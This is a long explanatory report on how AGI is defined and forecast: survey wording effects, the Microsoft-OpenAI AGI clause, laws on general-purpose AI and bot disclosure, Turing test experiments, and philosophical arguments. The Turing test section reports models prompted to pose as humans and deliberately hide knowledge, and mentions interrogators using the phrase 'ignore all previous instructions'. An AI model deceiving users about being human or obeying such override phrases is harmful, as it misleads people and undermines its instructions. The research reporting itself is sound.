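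The survey's respondents were mostly academics in Europe and North America who were interested enough in intelligence to answer questions about it. Even so, another 86 people started the survey and didn't finish. Many stopped right after the questions about themselves, when they would have had to specify what they meant by "intelligence".

### How wording moves forecasts

The best-known forecasts by AI researchers avoid the term AGI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first published in 2024, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the same survey, 774 people answered another question about the "full automation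 of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone put it into practice.

The forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each person's three combinations of year and probability, then averaging the curves.

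The gap was not a chance result, since the same two questions had produced gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Before the automation question, they asked people when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and told them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind. They also told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though it's hard to believe that this explains a 69-year gap.

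Smaller changes to the question also affected the forecasts, even when the milestone stayed the same. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half estimated its chance of happening by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who estimated chances.

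People often quote 2047 as the date when AI researchers expect AGI, although neither question mentions AGI and "every task" is a higher standard than most definitions set. The survey is also three years old. Its respondents thought solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was among the few tasks that would probably take machines more than ten years, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared less than three years later.

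The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. People must also be able to buy it, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as hiring a person. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

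The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047. News reports tend to repeat only the year. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 moves the overall 50% point to the later 2050s.

A question about when a panel will agree that a machine meets the definition can be clearly settled, unlike most forecasts of AGI. But panellists have to predict one another's opinions. If a machine met the definition in 2035 and the panel took five years to be convinced, the right answer would be 2040.

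An earlier survey in the same series, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who answers 30% for "rapid" is predicting that 30% of the panel will choose it, which is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out this difference. One critic also complained that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI.

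In late 2025, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can, at 50% by 2028. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Milestone | Who made the forecast | What machines must do | Forecast |
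|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 774 AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
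| Minimal AGI | Legg, November 2026 | The mental tasks that people typically can do | About 65% before 2028 |

Some of the difference between Legg and the panel comes from their definitions. A machine that could do what a typical person can would be far from outperforming nine in ten lawyers at law and nine in ten engineers at engineering. The panel's AGI also has to be affordable, and most of the panel has to notice it. Another reason is that the panel answered months before GPT-6 Astra came out, whereas Legg had seen what it could do.

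But definitions can't explain all of the difference, because Legg and the median expert also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind. Full AGI includes inventing new scientific theories, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard in most respects. His timeline would put full AGI in the early 2030s, well before the year by which the panel's experts saw even a 25% chance. Legg may know more about the pace of AI progress, though he works for a company that is trying to build AGI.

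Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years is further evidence that a stricter definition doesn't always come with a later date. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. To pass the "Einstein Test" he has proposed for it, a machine that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which almost no human could do. Yet his date is close to the one Legg gives for a machine that only has to match typical people.

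The institute's own post shows how easily definitions shift. Its main text sets the standard at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, since the best lawyer in the world is much better than one at the 90th percentile.

Some forecasters have dropped the general term and name narrower milestones instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about AI timelines are "talking about different things", and that careful ones say which they mean. He distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. In November 2026 he thought it somewhat less than 50% likely that the first would exist by the end of 2027. These names are clumsy and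 unfamiliar outside the field, but they make it much easier to tell whether two people disagree.

### What a label does to opinions

A name can also change how people feel about a machine. Journalists, policymakers and researchers use many names for software that makes or supports decisions about people, and Markus Langer and colleagues suspected that the choice had consequences. For a 2022 paper whose title begins *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, they ran two experiments with members of the public, one with 397 participants and the other with 622, in which they changed the term and compared the responses.

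Langer and colleagues found that the term used for a system affected how complex people thought it was. When people read descriptions of the software in use, the term also affected judgements such as how far they trusted it. Two otherwise identical psychology studies might therefore get different results if one used "algorithm" and the other "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues also warn that a company could choose a term to win people over.

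"Artificial general intelligence" was not one of the terms they tested, so the results don't show which way it would influence people. But the phrase very likely has some effect, because it contains the word "intelligence" and has a reputation from films and headlines. Any replacement very likely would too. A name that suggests a machine is humanlike might well make people trust or fear it more before they have seen it do anything.

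Gao's later polls of the American public, which he ran through a commercial service, are a rougher example. When he asked about building superintelligent AI, 6% thought it was a good idea and 75% a bad one. When he asked about AI that recursively improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against. Support was low for both, but half as high when the question described the AI as superintelligent.

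In another poll, Gao wanted to know how many Americans think AGI is possible. He described superhuman AI instead of using the term, because people he had stopped on the street almost never knew it. The share who thought such AI possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later. Many researchers would call what he described superintelligence and say that AGI could exist without it.

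### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, in one of the most valuable contracts in the industry, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI had no test for AGI. It explained on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point.

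Under the clause, OpenAI could free itself from obligations to Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI, so Microsoft had good reason not to leave the matter to OpenAI's board. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial definition in 2023. By that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors could claim.

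Accountants can verify a profit, but no one can verify that a machine does "most economically valuable work". However, profit depends on more than what a machine can do. If a rival cut its prices and OpenAI's profits fell, its models would be further from AGI under this definition even though they hadn't changed. OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year, so the threshold also put AGI a long way off, which suited Microsoft. Højer and colleagues would expect most of their respondents to be skeptical of such a definition, since it leaves out generalization, adaptability and reasoning.

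In October 2025, the companies signed a new agreement under which OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had built AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify its declaration. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even ones that came after AGI, so the declaration mattered much less than before. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and the exclusive right of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it was otherwise due to keep until 2030.

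The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give them a standard to apply. A panel is a sensible way to settle a dispute when nobody trusts either party to do it, but it doesn't supply a definition. Experts who disagreed about AGI before joining would presumably have kept disagreeing, with billions of dollars depending on their vote.

The panel never had to make a decision. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* notes that the AGI clause is gone.

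The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies held talks because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. There is no direct evidence that the lawyers gave up on defining AGI. Still, both companies described the new terms as clearer and more predictable, and OpenAI's wording about the payments is obviously aimed at the old reliance on AGI. The new terms use dates and a cap instead.

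After the change, nothing in OpenAI's published terms with Microsoft depended on whether its president was right when he talked of an "AGI era" in September 2026. Two years earlier, the same statement from OpenAI's board might have led to a lawsuit.

### Why laws use other words

The best-known AI statutes don't define AGI, and none makes a company's duties begin when it builds AGI. The US defence authorization act for 2026 does use the term, however, in ordering the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. The vague term does no harm there, since a committee can study a subject that isn't precisely defined.

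American law has defined plain "artificial intelligence" since the defence act for 2019, which lists five kinds of system that count. One kind is "designed to think or act like a human" and another is designed to act rationally, so Congress avoided choosing between two old ideas of what AI is for.

An official definition of AGI can easily be inconsistent. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only matched people would meet the first condition but not the second, and most researchers would call a machine that met both a superintelligence. If Congress had copied this wording into a funding law, it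 would have been unclear which kind of machine the money was for.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI. The term reflects a problem with the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have regulated AI according to its use. A program that sorted job applications would have faced strict rules, and a spam filter hardly any. A large language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no particular use. One company might build it into hiring software and another might use it to write birthday poems. The company selling the hiring software may not know how the model was trained, so it needs the developer's help to meet its own duties.

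Lawmakers therefore added duties for developers of the models themselves, who must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. A model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so applying it doesn't require deciding which humans a model should match.

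Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 calculations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. AlphaFold 3 would probably not qualify either, because it predicts the structures of molecules, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as general-purpose. So the term "general-purpose" is also vague, though much less so than AGI.

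The EU AI Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The threshold is meant to identify models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so the Act compares models with each other rather than with humans. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a calculation threshold, set at 10^26.

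Computing power is a crude substitute for ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk. The threshold is attractive to regulators because a company knows roughly how much computing power it has bought. If the strict rules had started at AGI, every developer would have had a reason to deny having built it, just as OpenAI once had a reason to claim it had. By most definitions of AGI, the rules would also have applied to no model on sale in 2024, and legislators wanted rules for models people were already using.

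### Laws about mistaking a machine for a person

Legislators have avoided making human-level ability a legal condition, but several laws depend on whether people could mistake a machine for a human. An early example is a 2018 California law on bots, which it defines as online accounts that run almost entirely without a person. The law forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

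That law requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to prove. Newer laws are based on the effect instead. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly tell the consumer otherwise. Another California law, in force since the start of 2026, covers companion chatbots, which keep up something like a relationship with their users. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, the company must disclose that it isn't.

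Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant in the circumstances. Developers therefore have to provide a notice whenever there is room for doubt, whereas Maine requires none for a chatbot that almost nobody would mistake for a person. The difference would matter for a phone line with a slightly stilted synthetic voice that might fool one caller in twenty.

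China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require a prominent label on services such as chatbots that imitate a person's writing, if they might confuse or mislead the public.

These laws come closer than any others to behavioural indistinguishability, but they set a much lower bar than philosophers usually have in mind. They concern ordinary people, such as a customer who wants a billing problem solved, who may be tired, in a hurry and not on the lookout for machines. The judge in Turing's test knows that one of the two players is a machine and can ask anything.

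The machine doesn't have to be capable, either. Højer and colleagues mention the Eliza effect, people's strong tendency to credit even simple chatbots with knowledge and insight. It is named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, which mostly turned its users' statements into questions. A program that simple could need a notice in Maine if it fooled reasonable customers, but a machine that designed new drugs and never talked to anyone would not.

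No legislature has needed a name for a machine that people can't tell from a human. The laws describe the situation in a clause, and courts decide whether a reasonable person would be misled. This works because the duty to disclose is simple and easy to meet, usually with a line of text at the top of a chat window.

California's companion law goes further when the company knows that a user is a minor. At least every three hours during a long conversation, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break and that it is not human. Teenagers who already know it is not human still get the reminder, so the legislators were evidently worried about more than users mistaking a chatbot for a person.

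## Experiments on telling machines from people

The judges in most experiments are trying to identify a machine, unlike the customers whom chatbot laws protect. The usual design still comes from Turing's 1950 paper.

### A party game and a forecast

Turing started from a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by typing that his longest strands of hair are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, but both players can claim to be the woman.

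Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. If men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, the machine would also have to win about 30. He was vague about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a person. Researchers now usually have a human and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

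Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake these numbers for the pass mark. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), for example, includes the corresponding 30% error rate in its description of the test, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's forecast was separate from his criterion. A machine that interrogators correctly identified two times out of three would fulfil the forecast, although they could clearly tell it from a person.

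### Five minutes with two strangers

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at UC San Diego, began with a simpler design in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Their 2023 paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with the best instructions they tried. Interrogators judged real people to be human only 66% of the time, so GPT-4's rate, though close to chance, was well below the human one.

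An interrogator who talks to only one partner cannot compare it with another and may lean towards calling everyone human. Turing's three-way game avoids this because exactly one of the two partners is a person. This format is probably also harder for the machine. In earlier three-way experiments, interrogators correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machines' replies, with a longer wait for longer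 messages.

All the language models received the rules of the game, some recent news, and the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after a preliminary trial of five sets of instructions. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s.

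The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

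The persona doubled the rate at which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person. GPT-4o was tested only without a persona, so its 21% rate is weak evidence of how human it could seem. In an earlier test, where each interrogator talked to one partner at a time, GPT-4o had a persona, and interrogators took it for a person 77% of the time.

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and places to eat lunch. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

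### What 56% can show

LLaMa's 56% is harder to interpret than GPT-4.5's 73%. Suppose 100 interrogators each judge one game and 56 pick the machine. If they had all tossed coins, 56 or more would have picked it about one time in seven. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result:

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) = 0.56 ± 0.097

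If 56 out of 100 interrogators pick the machine as the human, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 66%. It includes 50%, so the interrogators may have been guessing. If 560 out of 1,000 pick the machine, the percentage is the same but the interval shrinks to between 53% and 59%. This interval excludes 50%, so guessing no longer explains the result, and interrogators pick the machine more often than they pick the person.

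If a machine passes whenever its win rate doesn't differ significantly from 50%, a smaller experiment makes passing easier. With only ten games, a machine could lose seven and its win rate would still not differ significantly from 50%. To show that a machine is about as convincing as a person, researchers would have to decide beforehand how close to 50% is close enough. If they chose 45% to 55%, they would need nearly 400 games, even if the machine won exactly half of them, and no machine in the experiment played that many.

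Jones and Bergen addressed this problem in two ways. They used ELIZA as a check, because interrogators who were clicking at random would have picked it as the human about half the time too. They also tested whether any machine did better than 50%. GPT-4.5 with its persona clearly did, winning 185 of 254 games, with a confidence interval of about 67% to 78%. LLaMa did better than chance with the Prolific group, but not with the undergraduates.

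Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, so strictly speaking it was not indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who always reversed her first choice would have been right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this but reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one of two real people might well be chosen more often than the other. They think interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea of a person better than the actual people did.

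If so, the result may not last. The interrogators were never told whether they had chosen correctly, so they could not learn that the introvert who used slang was often the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether practice with feedback would help.

### Longer chats and other judges

Five minutes may be too short to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which every conversation lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above chance. LLaMa won 84 of 151 games, with an interval of about 48% to 64%, so its result, like the 56 out of 100 above, is compatible with chance.

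The interrogators didn't do noticeably better in the longer chats, even though these had nearly three times as many messages. Knowing more about language models didn't consistently help them either. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more for future work, along with tests that use experts in AI or psychology as judges.

Language doesn't seem to be much of a barrier to imitating people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' own criterion, but the experiment was very small. If the undecided judges are left out, the interval for how often the model fools people runs from about 31% to 66%, so the true rate at which judges catch it might be as high as two in three.

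The clearest success by expert judges comes from medicine. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants rated diagnoses and treatment advice from doctors and from three small models. They recognized the models in 97% to 99% of ratings and the doctors in 99%. Expertise may not fully explain this, because the doctors typically wrote 20 words while the models' medians ranged from 53 to 99, so a layperson might have done well from length alone. But the consultants also judged Llama 3's advice potentially unsafe in 54% of cases, compared with 1% for the doctors, which a layperson would probably have missed.

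Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité that used language models as the judges. Seven models from about mid-2025 could each ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. They identified only three of 49 machines that had minimal instructions, and none that had a detailed persona. They correctly identified the human volunteers in 123 of 140 games, but only because they called nearly everyone human. They judged 12% of the people to be machines, compared with 6% of the minimally instructed machines.

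AI judges do better when they can compare two conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave models pairs of finished dialogues, one between two humans and one between a human and a machine, and had them pick the all-human one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76%. The two studies used different conversations, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest that machine-written chat often contains clues to its origin, even if people tend to miss them.

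People are better than machines at telling human speech from machine speech. Li and colleagues report that listeners identified all nine speech systems they tested as machines. The listeners correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine, and 73% of all dialogues. Nine AI judges, several of which labeled almost everything human, averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

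Researchers have also run tests beyond conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) describes 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, on tasks that included captioning pictures, estimating colours and predicting where people look. It reports that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing.

The evidence suggests that ordinary people texting for up to 15 minutes can't reliably tell a good language model from a person if the model has been told how to act. None of these experiments shows that a model could pass as human over a week of messages or with a practised judge. The systems tested in speech did not pass as human.

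### Knowing less on purpose

Few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried to measure intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though they may have been more skilful players anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love.

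Some of the interrogators' most accurate verdicts were based on what a witness didn't know. One reason they gave was that the witness had failed to answer something "that any AI should know". To pass as human, a model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, much as Turing had suggested that a machine get sums wrong on purpose. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and often needed people to tell them how.

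GPT-4.5 won 73% of its Turing test games when prompted to adopt a persona and 36% without one. Its abilities were the same in both cases, and the persona changed only which of them it displayed. ELIZA, which has almost no abilities, did about as well as GPT-4o, and some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may test humanlikeness more than intelligence.

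Turing also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and he accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person. He called this a very strong objection, but thought it needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. His reply is reasonable if the test is only a way of recognizing some thinking machines, but it also means that we learn very little about what a machine can do from its failure.

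### Adding a body

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Stevan Harnad (2001) treats the party game as Turing's way of introducing a much more serious standard than a test lasting a few minutes. A machine should be able to correspond with any number of pen pals, for a lifetime if necessary, just as a person could. Harnad considers fooling 70% of people once scientifically meaningless, so he would presumably think the same of GPT-4.5's 73%.

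Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, argued that words aren't enough to test a machine and proposed the Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine must be able to do everything that real people do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from the real thing. It would have to be a robot, though it wouldn't have to look human. Harnad thought the lovable robots of Star Wars had already made audiences less likely to judge a machine by its metal body.

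Harnad's reasoning is partly that imitating a fragment of human ability is too easy. Engineers can build a chess player in many ways that have nothing to do with how people think, but far fewer designs could do everything a person does. He also thinks words must eventually connect to things the speaker has seen or handled, because someone who tried to learn a language from only a dictionary would go from one unknown word to the next forever. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects indefinitely without ever having encountered any. Language models make this easier to imagine, although nobody has tested one for anything like a lifetime.

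Giving the machine a body also protects the test against an objection by John Searle. Searle imagined following a program's rules for answering messages in Chinese. He could send perfect replies without understanding a word, so he concluded that running the program can't be what produces understanding. Harnad agrees, but points out that the argument depends on a person being able to do everything the program does, and nobody can take the place of a robot's cameras and then report seeing nothing.

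A stricter test could require the robot's insides to match a person's as well. Harnad rejects this with a story in which someone learns that nine friends of forty years are artificial. Three have insides unlike a human's, three work like humans inside but are made of synthetic materials, and three are made of real biological molecules. He asks which friends could safely lose their civil rights, and expects people to answer that none could. He claims that people have no better evidence than behaviour about one another's minds, though he doesn't claim that behaviour proves the friends have minds.

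No machine is close to passing the Total Turing Test. Robots recently succeeded at 12% of household tasks, and their failures at the rest would distinguish them from people.

### Work instead of conversation

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, set out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, drops the requirement that a machine seem human. The subject, either a computer system or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, even if it works faster than any human could.

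Ng bases his criticism of the original test on the Loebner Prize, a competition that put Turing's idea into practice. To fool the judges, programs needed to imitate typing errors, perhaps more than they needed intelligence. He also wants to temper claims about AGI, which he says have led some high school students to avoid whole fields of study, and he would welcome a competition in which every AI system failed. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make 1 million*, had already proposed judging results instead of conversation, but only for making money.

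Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must do, and a convincing version of his test would need many judges and many kinds of work. Each trial takes days and needs a skilled professional for comparison, so the test would cost far more than a five-minute chat.

His own example shows that how well a program does a job can depend on how human it seems. Callers may hang up when they realize they are talking to a machine, so a program might do better at a call centre if callers took it for a person. In the EU, the developer of such a program would have to make sure callers knew it was a machine.

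## Whether a machine that behaves like a human needs a different name

Suppose a remote colleague passed for a person for years and then turned out to be a program. "AGI" would describe what the program can do. Someone might still want another word for it, either because it behaves so much like a person or because, despite that, it isn't one.

Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether a machine that behaves like a human could think, understand, be intelligent or be conscious. They have mostly used these words rather than the newer term AGI. If the words apply to the machine just as they apply to people, it doesn't need a special name. If it lacks something that humans have, a separate name could warn people of that.

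### Letting the old words stretch

Turing didn't propose a new verb for what machines do, because he expected the ordinary use of "think" to expand to include them. He considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the twentieth century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

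Turing noted that people usually follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. If people accept a neighbour's behaviour as good enough evidence that she thinks, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine. Turing compared his game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has only learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a candidate whether a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day could use a spring day instead. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that anyone would still call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it kept up answers like these.

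Turing predicted a change in both usage and opinion, and whether he was right depends on which of the two one considers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the prediction "mightily" fulfilled, because people say that missiles seek heat and that computers search for printers, and would find it hard to talk any other way. This is weak evidence, since people also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open without meaning that it knows anything in the way its owner does. Many people now say that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for a reply, but when Højer and colleagues asked researchers directly, fewer than three in ten called the language models of the time intelligent.

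### Oscar and the robots' robots

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, went further and argued that there may be nothing to find out about whether a robot really has sensations. He imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as people. The best explanation of what Oscar does involves beliefs, preferences and sensations, related to one another as they are in humans. When Oscar sees something red, a part called flip-flop 72 switches on, and Oscar reports that something looks red. Oscar can say this without having heard of flip-flops, just as an ancient Greek could report a pain without knowing about the nervous system.

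Putnam puts Oscar's "sensations" in what he calls "raised-eyebrow" quotes. The quotes in effect give machines a separate vocabulary, which is what people who want a new name are asking for. Putnam then imagines that the robots build robots of their own, which he spells ROBOTS. A robot philosopher might insist that robots have sensations, whereas ROBOTS only have "sensations" and nobody can ever know whether there is more to it. This looks silly to a human reader. The robot knows all the physical and psychological facts about the ROBOT and has no reason to suppose the ROBOT has some further hidden property. Putnam suggests that people are in exactly the same position toward robots.

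He concludes that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community or as machines. Until they do, it is neither true nor false that Oscar is conscious.

Putnam reached this view after finding every argument on either side bad. Some people argued that a robot plays back its jokes as a record player plays music, so the wit belongs to the programmer. He replied that a robot could start out as helpless as a baby, grow up among people and invent jokes its programmer never thought of. The philosopher Paul Ziff had suggested to him that being alive depends on structure. If a flower in your garden turns out to consist of gears and wheels, you call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam thought this works for plants because they don't do much, but that the organization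 of behaviour should count for more in something that acts like a person. Given the choice, he would call Oscar conscious, since discriminating by the hardness of a body's parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

This is a good argument against a separate vocabulary, but it doesn't cover every machine that behaves like a human. Oscar shares human psychology, which Putnam says is not the same as behaving similarly. He also sets aside as uninteresting any robot whose brain is "merely a library of predetermined behavior routines". A judge who sees only a transcript can't tell which sort of robot produced it.

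"Decision" may also be too strong a word for what would happen. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the same symposium, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". But he didn't doubt that people faced with a robot that talked incessantly might "helplessly" accept it as one of them.

### Searle and the burnt hamburger

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that such questions are up to us. Critics told him that understanding comes in degrees and that we sometimes have to decide whether someone understands. He agreed, but thought this beside the point because some cases are clear. He understood English stories well, French ones less well, German ones even less and Chinese ones not at all, and his car understood nothing.

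His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it. Using stored information about restaurants, the program could answer, as a person would, that he didn't. Supporters took this to mean that the program understood the story.

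Searle's reply was the Chinese Room, the argument that Harnad hoped to escape by giving the machine a body. A man in a room gets a script, a story and questions, all in Chinese, and answers the questions by following English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He also answers questions about English stories. Readers outside find both sets of answers equally good, but the man understands only the English. Searle concluded that two systems could both pass the Turing test although only one of them understood anything.

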